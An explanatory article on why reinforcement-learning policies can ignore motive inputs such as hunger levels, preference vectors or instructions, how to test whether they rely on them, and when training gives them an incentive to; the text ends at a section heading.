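# Decorrelating motive variables from observations during training so that a policy relies on them

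## What is a motive variable, and why would a trained policy ignore one?

A motive variable is a number, or a short list of numbers, given to an artificial agent as an input to represent what it currently needs or prefers, such as a hunger level, a fear level, or a set of weights over competing objectives. Designers intend it to steer the agent, so that the same scene leads the agent to eat when the hunger level is high and do something else when it is low. But if the agent's surroundings during training already indicate how hungry it is, the learning algorithm can produce a policy that responds only to the surroundings and ignores the hunger level. Decorrelation methods address this problem by changing the training data so that the agent's observations no longer predict its motive.

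Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the contents of nearby squares on a grid, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, and the reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designers intended. Many algorithms also learn a value function. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the total reward to expect from a given starting point if the agent keeps to a particular policy. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

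The policy of an agent with a motive variable, π(a | o, m), gives the probability of action a given the observation o and the motive value m. The reward usually depends on m as well, since food should give more reward when the agent is hungry. Reliance is how much the policy's behavior changes when m changes and o is held fixed. A network can receive m at every step and still have zero reliance, because training may leave that input with no influence on the output.

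### Preferences, drives and emotion values

The simplest motive variable is one that a person sets from outside. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment gives several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for saving energy, and a preference vector w holds a weight for each. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, describes the usual set-up, in which the agent's reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards and one policy π(a | s, w) serves every w, so a user can steer it after training by changing w. Suppose an action earns a reward of 4 for speed and 1 for energy. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on energy, its weighted reward is 3.4, and with the weights swapped it is 1.6.

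When this works, changing the motive variable visibly changes the agent's behavior. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) had an agent play Tetris for 1,000 steps. Halfway through, they changed its preference weights to favor rotating pieces instead of dropping them quickly and making combos. After a short lag, the agent rotated pieces noticeably more often, with no further training.

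A drive, by contrast, changes as the agent acts. It measures how far some internal quantity, such as stored energy, lies from its target. The idea comes from the psychology of the 1940s, and Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it a form that a learning algorithm can use. Write h for the internal state and D(h) for its distance from the target. The reward for a step is the reduction in that distance:

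r = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Take an agent whose energy target is 10 and whose energy stands at 6. A meal worth 3 units moves it to 9, the distance falls from 4 to 1, and the reward is 3. The same meal at an energy of 10 overshoots, the distance grows from 0 to 3, and the reward is −3. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, stress this property: food has no fixed worth, and for an overfed agent it counts as a punishment. With several internal quantities D can be a weighted sum of the separate distances, or some other measure of distance. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, as long as the agent discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward is the same one that keeps the discounted sum of deviations lowest. (Without discounting the steps cancel, and only the first and last internal states matter.)

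Since the reward depends on h, the agent needs information about h. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) notes that designers therefore have to include the internal variables in the agent's state, either all of them or only the strongest drive. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, the network receives information about the outside world and about the agent's own body as separate inputs.

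An emotion value is different because the agent computes it from what it perceives. Fear, for example, may rise with collisions or with the number of threats in sight. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) uses six such values. One is "coping potential", the share of threats outside the agent's view, which is 0.75 when two of eight threats are visible. The survey describes several systems that give the agent an emotion as input alongside the state. One of them, a social robot named Maggie, learned separate action values for when its fear was active.

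One agent can have both a drive and an emotion value. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated vehicles a "motivational gate", which tracks battery level and mission time, and an "affective representation", which rates radio signals from the surroundings as good or bad. Both affect learning through the reward. The gate depends on how the agent has spent its resources, while the affective representation depends on what its sensors pick up.

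How easily a motive variable can be decorrelated from observations depends on where its value comes from. A designer can draw a preference vector at random, independently of the state of the world. A drive depends on the agent's own history, which the observation often partly reveals. For example, a robot with a low battery is usually far from its charger. An emotion value computed from the current observation is the hardest case, because the observation predicts it perfectly.

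### The lamp at the junction

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. An agent stands at a junction. Food always lies to the left and water always to the right. The agent is either hungry or thirsty, equally often, and its motive variable records which. Going to the resource it needs earns a reward of 1, and going to the other earns 0. (This is the homeostatic reward in simplified form, without the penalty for overshooting.)

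A lamp also hangs at the junction and shows red or blue. During training, its colour matches the motive (red for hunger, blue for thirst) with probability p and is wrong otherwise. The lamp doesn't affect where the food is or what the agent needs.

The designers want a policy that goes left when the agent is hungry and right when it is thirsty. Another possible policy goes left when the lamp is red and right when it is blue, and never uses the motive variable. When p is close to 1, this lamp-reading policy is a shortcut, meaning a rule that earns nearly full reward in training by using the observation and ignoring the motive. When p is exactly 1, the two policies behave identically in training. They differ in a conflict case, where the observation suggests one action and the motive calls for another. For example, if the agent is thirsty and the lamp is red, the lamp-reading policy goes left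 to the food, while the intended policy goes right.

### Why training can leave the motive unused

The most direct reason a policy ignores a motive variable is that the observation already predicts the motive. Little evidence for this comes from agents with drives. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The instruction is comparable to a hunger level because it is a separate input that should decide what the robot does in a given scene.

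*LangForce* (2026) states the problem as a bound on conditional mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about a second when a third is already known. Once the image v is known, the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction: I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). If each kitchen scene in the data is paired with only one instruction, both sides are close to zero. A policy that uses the instruction then fits the data no better than one that ignores it, so the data don't favor the policy that uses it. *LangForce* concludes that such data prevent a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image supplies, which is slightly too strong because a policy with that dependence would fit the data equally well.

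*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second imbalance. A recorded robot movement contains many image-action pairs but only one instruction, so images and actions vary far more than language does, and a freshly initialised network learns to predict the action from the image. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, on a benchmark that either moves the objects or changes the instruction to name a different object in the scene. Both policies scored 0% under both changes. The failures on moved objects could have other causes, since the instruction stays the same there, but the overall pattern is consistent with policies that had learned which actions go with familiar images.

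*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares how policies respond to instructions in two parts of the LIBERO robot benchmark. Most parts of LIBERO give each layout a single task. In one of these, LIBERO-Object, earlier researchers changed the object that the instruction named, and four policies, including GR00T N1.7, still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen, Jang and colleagues found that the instruction did determine which task two versions of GR00T N1.7 carried out. The versions had different training, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the same kind of network can use or neglect an input depending on whether the scene alone reveals the task.

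When the lamp and the motive are equally good guides, which one the network uses depends partly on how easy each is to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The classifier relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the classifier favoured the circle even after they made its colour less reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

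The parallel with a large, bright lamp is close, though these were classifiers and not agents with motives. It does not settle whether a given agent will rely on the lamp or on its hunger level. A hunger level is often one number next to an image of thousands of pixels, which makes it less available. But the network receives that number directly, whereas it has to work out the lamp's colour from the image, and Hermann and colleagues found that features buried under more layers of transformation are harder for a network to use. Availability also depends on the statistics of the data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut in a set of bird photographs became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rose. Raising p would then make the lamp both a better guide and easier for the network to learn.

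Sometimes, though, a policy ignores its motive because the motive doesn't change which action is best. *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability in Control Theory* (2025) illustrates this with a grid of four squares and a hidden "mode" that the agent never observes. In one version, the mode has no effect on movement, so going right is best in either mode and the agent loses nothing by not observing it. In the other, one mode reverses every action, so the best move depends on the mode and the agent settles on an inferior policy. Similarly, if food and water were both to the left of the junction, going left would be correct for a hungry agent and a thirsty one, and ignoring the motive would do no harm. It becomes a problem when the agent moves to a place where food and water are apart, because training has not taught it to choose between them.

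The training data is not the only possible cause. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies given a preference vector can collapse into a safe average behaviour that stays the same when the preferences change. They attribute this to the optimisation. In their robot-control tasks, the learning signals from different objectives conflicted in 36 to 53% of training steps, and adding them up early cancelled much of the signal. Changing the training data would not obviously fix this.

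### What a disconnected motive costs its designers

People use a motive variable both to predict a robot's behavior and to change it. Someone who reads "fear: 0.9" on a robot's display expects caution, and someone who turns the fear down expects the robot to become bolder. If the policy ignores the variable, the reading is misleading and changing it has no effect on behavior. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, argue that emotion in a machine improves transparency and trust only when people can observe the variables that shape its decisions and when its expressions are consistent with its actions.

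Some designers deliberately give an agent an emotion that has no effect on its learning or behaviour. The 2017 survey calls this category "epiphenomenon". The agent might compute the emotion to show it to a human companion, which can be a reasonable choice for a sociable robot. A motive that training has disconnected looks the same from outside, but its designers believe it affects behaviour.

A policy that ignores its motive variable may still get good scores on ordinary performance measures. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared an agent that received a preference vector with agents that did not. In a multiplayer battle game, an agent without the vector had the best hypervolume, a standard measure of how good a range of trade-offs an agent achieves. It scored 1.33, while the agent with the vector scored 0.37. They call the interface between the user's intent and the agent's behaviour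 "broken" if nobody can reliably assess whether the user's control works.

When a robot's policy ignores its instruction, the consequences can be physical. Jang and colleagues gave six vision-language-action policies an empty instruction, which an operator might well take to mean "do nothing". All six started moving in every episode, and five went on to complete some task in the scene in 30.5–94.0% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of them.

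## How can one test whether a policy uses its motive variable?

High reward in training does not show that a policy relies on its motive, because a policy that ignores the motive can earn almost as much reward as one that uses it. If the lamp at the junction matches the motive 95% of the time, a policy that follows the lamp averages 0.95 per trial, while one that follows the motive averages 1. Low error on new data does not show reliance either if that data contains the same correlation. Lee (2026), in *How Force Enters Matters*, compared four versions of a robot policy that lowers a suction cup onto a box and should stop at contact. On recordings not used in training, all four matched the expert's movements to within 0.84–0.96 mm per step. But when Lee altered the force signal that should have stopped the arm, one version did not react and another backed away from the box.

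So a useful test has to break the correlation between observation and motive, at least while the test runs.

### Clamping and swapping the motive

To clamp a motive variable, the tester feeds the trained policy the same constant at every step but still computes the reward from the agent's real need. If the motive input at the junction is always "hungry", the intended policy goes left every time and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5, while the lamp-reading policy's average reward does not change.

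Robotics researchers often clamp an instruction by replacing it with an empty string. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this to three policies on the LIBERO benchmark. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen, both policies dropped to about 10%, and even those successes seem coincidental. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave the same two kinds of policy empty or gibberish instructions in that kitchen. The policies fell back on a default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the task wanted.

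Clamping a motive variable to a constant can mislead because the constant may lie outside the training range. If hunger ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in training, a policy that fails when hunger is clamped to 0 may be failing because it never saw that value in training. An empty instruction has the same problem. It is safer to clamp the variable at several values that occurred in training.

A swap test keeps the observation fixed, replaces the motive value with another one from training, and compares the policy's action probabilities. Averaged over many observations, the comparison gives a measure of reliance:

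R(π) = E[ D( π(· | o, m), π(· | o, m′) ) ]

Here m and m′ are two motive values, E is the average over observations and pairs of values, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Total variation is a convenient choice for D. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each action, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. If an agent facing a red lamp goes left 80% of the time when hungry and 60% when thirsty, the total variation is 0.2. The lamp-reading policy scores 0 and the intended policy scores 1.

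The tester has to draw the motive values independently of the observation. If the lamp always matched the motive and the test used only the pairs that occurred in training, each observation would come with a single motive value and even the intended policy would score 0. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) uses conditional mutual information to study policies that receive a goal as input. This is the average divergence between the policy's actions for a known goal and its actions averaged over the goals that go with the observation. It depends on the data as well as the policy, so it would also be 0 if each observation came with only one goal.

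Robot policies usually output movements, so testers measure how far the movement shifts when the motive variable changes. Many also generate each movement from random noise, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of a robotic endoscope, therefore held the noise fixed along with the image and the robot's state. An empty instruction shifted the planned movement by 19.2 to 50.9 command units, depending on the task, and a scrambled sentence shifted it by 13.2 to 38.6. Some of that shift may be a reaction to odd input, so the distance alone is hard to interpret.

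For a continuous motive such as hunger, a measure that takes less compute is the slope, meaning how much the action changes when the motive changes very slightly. Zhou and colleagues used slopes to compare a policy's sensitivity to its goal with its sensitivity to its surroundings, but they warn that a slope is only a local measure. A policy that starts eating once hunger passes 0.5 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would appear to ignore hunger. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a related problem in two robot policies. They traced the instruction's influence by substituting internal activations, then compared the results with a faster approximation based on slopes. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

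A large divergence does not show that the motive matters for reward. The agent might only take a different route to the same food. A second measure, lost return, covers this:

L(π) = J(m) − J(m′)

J(m) is the average return when the policy receives the true motive, and J(m′) is the average return when it receives a motive drawn at random. The reward depends on the true motive in both cases. At the junction, a random motive matches the true one half the time, so L is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the intended policy and 0 for the policy that reads the lamp.

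When the motive is a drive such as hunger, the tester should overwrite the hunger input without changing the battery's charge, because changing the charge would alter what the agent needs and perhaps what it sees. In animals, experimenters have had to change the body, by withholding food or water. If the policy has a memory, the tester must also keep the new value in place for a while, because the response may lag. De las Heras Molins and colleagues attribute the short lag in their Tetris agent's response to a memory layer in its network.

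### Training a second policy without the motive

Another approach is to train a second policy on the same data without the motive variable. If this "blind" policy scores nearly as well, the observation alone is enough to earn most of the score.

*LangForce* did this with instructions in three pilot experiments on one vision-language-action model. In the first, on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the blind policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials on average and the policy with instructions in 47.8%. The training and test scenes were very similar, so the contents of a scene usually revealed the task.

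The second experiment used the four parts of LIBERO:

| Part of LIBERO | Success without the instruction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The blind policy did badly only in Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Its score there, 9.8%, is about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

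In the third experiment, the blind policy learned from two collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. Its training error reached 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions. *LangForce* calls these comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the blind policy almost never succeeded, while the ordinary version of the model averaged 55.2% success. *LangForce* treats this as its key evidence that a visual shortcut can fit the training data and then fail elsewhere. But a blind policy in a new setting has to guess the task as well as cope with unfamiliar images, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

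A small gap in the blind test shows that the data allow a shortcut, but the policy that received the motive may not have taken it. For example, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained one Tetris agent with the preference vector as an input and one without. The agents scored 5.82 and 5.71 respectively on expected utility, a standard measure, and this difference was negligible given how much the scores varied. But the agent with the vector did respond to it, and its return on each objective tended to rise with that objective's weight. Expected utility doesn't capture this response because, for each preference, it credits the agent with the best result it achieved under any preference. The result of a blind test therefore depends on the score used.

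### Conflict cases

A conflict test puts the agent in conflict cases, such as thirst under a red lamp, and records which cue it follows. This overlaps with the swap test, because changing the motive while keeping the lamp the same often creates a conflict, but in a conflict test the agent acts out the episode.

To test whether a policy uses its instructions, Fang and colleagues built a conflict benchmark called LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and replaces each instruction with one that the robot could carry out in the same scene but rarely or never saw there in training. The 50 tasks fall into four groups, in which the new instructions name objects that used to be background, ask for a different target, require several steps, or involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot finished the task, and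 measured the same two things for the scene's original training task.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Finished the instructed task | Touched the original object | Finished the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three policies finished the old task far more often than the one they had been given. Some of these failures could be due to a lack of skill, since the robots had little practice at the new tasks. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original object from the scene in one group of tasks and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. So the arm had been going to the familiar object instead of doing tasks it could sometimes do.

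These results also show that a clamp can make a policy seem to rely on a variable more than it does. In the Object part of LIBERO, an empty instruction cut π0's success from 98.8% to 26.8%. But when Fang and colleagues gave it a different instruction in those scenes, it touched the newly named object in 6.0% of trials and the original one in 59.4%.

Xie and Alanwar reduced the problem of unfamiliar tasks by swapping in only instructions from other training tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. In LIBERO-Object, where the layout reveals the original task, it completed the new task in 0–1% of episodes and the original one in 97–100%. A single policy trained on all parts of LIBERO showed the same difference. A policy can therefore rely almost completely on its motive variable in one situation and not at all in another. A hunger level, for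 example, might steer an agent in open ground but have no effect near a familiar feeding place. An average would hide this difference, so testers should report R(π) separately for different kinds of observation.

Xie and Alanwar also ran an experiment much like the lamp experiment. They fine-tuned a policy on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, one colour per task, so that the square always revealed the instruction. They then tested the policy with squares that conflicted with the instruction. It followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. They suggest that the base model could already use instructions, and so fitted the data without first learning to rely on the square. A perfect correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to run a conflict test, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

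A good conflict scene needs at least two physically possible actions, only one of which fits the motive. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal requirement for instructions. It also awards half the score for reaching the right object and half for lifting it. GR00T N1.7 often reached the right object but rarely lifted it, which a plain success rate would not have distinguished from choosing the wrong object. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) further isolates the cause of a failure by using pairs of trials that share the same starting view and differ in only one aspect of the goal.

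### Checking that the response is appropriate

A policy can respond strongly to its motive and still do the wrong thing. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or layouts. In 69% of trials, the robot performed a routine familiar from training, whether the original task, a different one, or a mixture. In 27%, it did or nearly did what the changed situation required. Some of the wrong routines were clearly reactions to the new wording, so a swap test would have counted them as reliance.

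*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies by requesting a different object in an unchanged scene and recording where the gripper first closed. Three policies went to the original task's location. The other three, all from the π0 family, gave an especially misleading result. They changed direction, but mostly went to where the new object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else. The equivalent for a drive would be an agent that gets hungry and walks to where the food was during training.

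To trace the cause in π0.5, Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection from the instruction to the action, leaving an indirect one through the image. This seemed to make no difference in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes. After they moved the objects, blocking the direct connection raised correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. The connection had been steering the arm towards the objects' original locations in both cases, which was correct only before the objects were moved.

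A policy can also respond by the wrong amount. In Lee's experiment, the steering input was contact force, a sensor reading rather than a need or preference, but it was meant to steer the policy in the same way. Pressing harder than 15 newtons could damage the battery cells in the boxes. A standard policy received the raw force readings. A modified one received only a short list of numbers computed from them, which entered through a layer that scales and shifts the network's internal signals. Lee froze the camera image, set the force input to chosen values, and measured how much of the commanded descent this cancelled. At 0% the input has no effect, at 100% the arm stops, and above 100% it retreats.

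When Lee inserted readings from a real first contact, both policies braked about equally, by 1.63 and 1.57 mm per frame, so a tester who used only those readings would have passed both. As Lee raised the force from 8 to 12 newtons, however, the standard policy's braking weakened from 1.41 to 1.12 mm per frame, while the modified policy's grew from 1.20 to 4.40, or 115% of its descent. The results on the real robot were consistent with this. The standard policy exceeded the force limit in all three attempts, and a modified policy of the same design stopped by itself in all nine. This is a small case study of one task, but it shows the value of testing a range of motive values. For a safety limit, designers most need to know how the policy responds at the upper end of that range, which went beyond the demonstrations, so the training data did not determine either policy's response there.

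Lee also trained a version that received both the computed numbers and the raw readings. Overriding the computed numbers had no effect, because the policy took its force information from the raw readings. Similarly, an agent with a hunger input might rely instead on a battery gauge in view of its camera. Changing the hunger input would not change its behavior, but the agent would still eat when its battery ran low.

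With preference vectors, testers can check whether raising an objective's weight raises the return the agent earns on it. de las Heras Molins and colleagues gave each agent 30 evenly spaced preference vectors and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, and −1 means that it always brought a lower one. For the Tetris agent, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87 across three objectives. In a multiplayer battle game, the correlation was 0.74 for gaining experience but only 0.06 for the objective concerning towers. In the game Snake, it was 0.96 for the objective concerning death but −0.66 for one called "corpse", so raising the "corpse" weight tended to lower the return on that objective. The researchers suspect a flaw in the reward design. A swap test would have detected that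 the agent's behaviour changed, but not that it changed in the wrong direction.

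## When does training make a policy need the motive variable?

Training favors a policy that uses its motive variable only if the best such policy earns more reward than the best policy that doesn't use it. The difference in reward depends on the training situations and the reward function, not on the network, so in simple cases a designer can calculate it before training.

### The value of reading the motive

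Write Q(o, m, a) for the average reward when the agent observes o, its true motive is m, and it takes action a. A policy that reads the motive can choose the best action for each value of m. A policy that doesn't read it has to choose one action for all the motives that occur with o. The gap between them at that observation is

G(o) = E[ maxₐ Q(o, m, a) ] − maxₐ E[ Q(o, m, a) ]

where E is the average over the motives that occur with o in training. The gap is never negative, because a policy that reads the motive can always make the same choice for every value of it. Averaging G(o) over all observations gives the gap for the training set.

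At the junction, where food lies to the left and water to the right, an agent under a red lamp is hungry with probability p. Going left earns an average reward of p, and going right earns 1 − p. As long as p is at least 0.5, the best policy without the motive follows the lamp and earns p. A policy that uses the motive earns 1, so the gap is 1 − p. The gap is 0.02 if the lamp predicts the motive correctly 98% of the time, and rises to 0.5 if the lamp is uninformative.

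The uncertainty about the motive that remains once the agent has seen the lamp, H(m | o), can also be measured in bits:

H(m | o) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0.14 bits at p = 0.98 and 1 bit at p = 0.5. The reward gap can change even when the number of bits doesn't. Suppose a wrong turn gives a reward of −9 instead of 0. At p = 0.98, the lamp-reading policy then averages 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20 while the information stays at 0.14 bits. A designer can therefore widen the gap by penalizing mistakes more heavily as well as by making the lamp less reliable.

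The gap also differs from the lost return L(π), which is 0.5 for the intended policy at every value of p. At p = 0.98, that policy receives only 0.02 more reward in training than following the lamp does.

For longer episodes, the same comparison applies to whole policies and their total reward. The observation then includes anything the policy remembers. An agent that remembers its last meal may be able to infer its hunger without a hunger input, which would shrink the gap even in a world without lamps. If an emotion value is a fixed function of the current observation, the gap is zero, because a policy could in principle compute the value itself.

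### How little a policy can lose by ignoring its instruction

*LangForce*'s bound on conditional mutual information limits how much information an instruction can add to an image. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues extend this bound to the training loss in imitation learning, where a network learns to assign high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data.

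The lowest loss that any policy can reach is the uncertainty about the action that its inputs leave. With the image v and the instruction ℓ, this is H(a | v, ℓ). With the image alone, it is H(a | v). The difference is the conditional mutual information between action and instruction, which can be written in two ways:

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen both the image and the action. It can't be negative, so the whole difference is at most H(ℓ | v). If the image almost determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is no larger than some small number ε, and therefore

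H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε

In words, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it.

The bound applies to a motive when m replaces ℓ and o replaces v. Suppose the junction agent learns from an expert who always goes the right way. A policy with the motive can reach a loss of 0, and one that sees only the lamp can reach 0.14 bits at p = 0.98. The bound is exact here because the expert's choice of direction reveals what the expert needed. But if food and water were both on the left, the action would be the same for either motive and the true difference would be 0, however uncertain the motive. The motive can reduce the loss by at most ε, so a large ε doesn't guarantee that the motive helps at all.

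The result rests on several assumptions:

- **It concerns imitation, not reward.** For a single choice, a similar limit does hold for reward. A policy without the motive can guess the likeliest motive and act on it, so the gap is at most the chance of a wrong guess times the largest possible cost of a mistake.
- **The network can represent the best policy, and training reaches it.** A network that stops short of its lowest loss may fall on either side of the bound.
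- **The motive takes separate values, as instructions do.** The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so a designer would first have to round the hunger level. Finer rounding then adds bits without making the motive any more useful.

Averaging over frames can also hide how much the instruction matters. Suppose each recording has 100 frames, and only the first leaves open which of two objects the robot should fetch, because in later frames the arm is already moving toward one of them. The instruction provides an average of about 0.01 bits per frame. A policy that ignores it scores almost as well on the training measure but fetches the wrong object half the time.

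Xu and colleagues add that gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to lower its loss, favours the policy without the instruction because that policy is simpler. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bound, which implies only that the two policies have similar losses.

The analysis builds on *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), which applies the bound to the features that a network extracts from the image. It assumes that the instruction can't add more to those features than it adds to the full image, which is false in general. For example, if a network at the junction can't yet distinguish red from blue, the motive is worth a full bit and a reward of 0.5 to that network, even if the lamp is right 98% of the time. The incentive to use the motive can therefore be large early in training and shrink as the network learns to distinguish the colors, so it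 matters which cue the network learns first.

### Motives have to disagree about actions

Making the motive independent of the observation creates a gap only if, at some observations, two motives that both occur in training have no best action in common. The junction shows how these two conditions combine. Unless stated otherwise, the agent is hungry and thirsty equally often, and a wrong turn earns 0.

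| Training situation | Best reward without the motive | Best reward with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp always right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp right 98% of the time | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Lamp no guide | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lamp no guide, food and water both on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp no guide, agent hungry 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the fourth case, the motive is fully independent of the lamp but still useless. In the last, a policy can earn 0.9 by always going left, without using the lamp or the motive. Similarly, most of the bird photographs in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* showed land birds, and this imbalance acted as a second shortcut alongside the one under study.

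Preference vectors can fail in the same way. Suppose one action earns 4 for speed and 1 for energy, and another earns 1 for speed and 4 for energy. The first is better whenever the weight on speed is above 0.5. If a designer draws that weight evenly between 0 and 1, a policy that reads it averages 3.25 and one that doesn't averages 2.5. If the designer draws it between 0.5 and 1, the first action is always at least as good, so reading the weight adds nothing. The weights are still random and independent of the observations, but they never change what the agent should do. Adding an action that earned 4 on both objectives would have the same effect, since it would be best at every weight.

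The lamp and the motive don't have to be fully independent either. If the lamp is right 98% of the time, the whole performance gap between the two policies comes from the other 2% of trials, the conflict cases. The motive-reading policy has an advantage in any training set where the lamp is sometimes wrong and mistakes are penalized.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which facts an optimal policy has reason to use. Each diagram has a node for each relevant fact, one for the agent's decision and one or more for its reward. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes that fact before acting.

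An observation is "material" if removing its arrow into the decision lowers the best reward the agent can achieve. A motive variable is material exactly when the gap is above zero. A fact has "value of information" if it would become material once the agent could observe it.

The diagram alone can often show that an observation isn't material, which is the case if the agent's other observations block every path connecting it to the reward. At the junction, an arrow runs directly from the agent's need to its reward, because the need determines what each turn is worth. Seeing the lamp doesn't block that arrow, so the diagram allows the motive to have value. If a programmer forgot to make the reward depend on hunger, the arrow would be missing, and the hunger input would have no value unless it carried information about the world, as a fear level might about threats out of view.

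The diagram can't show how large the value is. It looks the same whether the lamp is right half the time, which makes the gap 0.5, or always, which makes it 0. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives. A designer can use a diagram to find motives that can't matter, but has to calculate the gap for the rest.

Their second concept is the "response incentive". A fact has one if every optimal policy would, in at least some circumstances, act differently if the fact itself were changed. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In their hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Race doesn't improve the prediction once the school is given, so it has no value of information. Yet every optimal predictor responds to race, because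 changing a student's race could change the school and hence the prediction.

A motive can influence behaviour by the same indirect route, as with the agent that watches a battery gauge instead of using its hunger input. If the designers wire the lamp to the battery so that it always turns red when the agent needs food, every optimal policy responds to hunger, although the hunger input isn't material. If a clock sets both the lamp and the hunger instead, changing the hunger alone doesn't change the lamp. A policy that reads only the lamp would still be optimal in training but wouldn't respond to that change, so there would be no response incentive either.

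*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same idea, lists three conditions a diagram must meet to allow a response incentive. The fact must influence something the agent observes, the agent's decision must influence the reward, and that observation must be connected to the reward by a path that the other observations don't block.

Both papers analyze a single decision, which suits a preference vector that stays fixed. Hunger is harder to analyze this way because it depends on the agent's earlier choices and affects its later ones. For hunger, the analysis has to take one decision at a time and assume a policy for the rest. The analysis also describes optimal policies, and a trained network's policy may not be optimal.

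### Tasks that exclude one another

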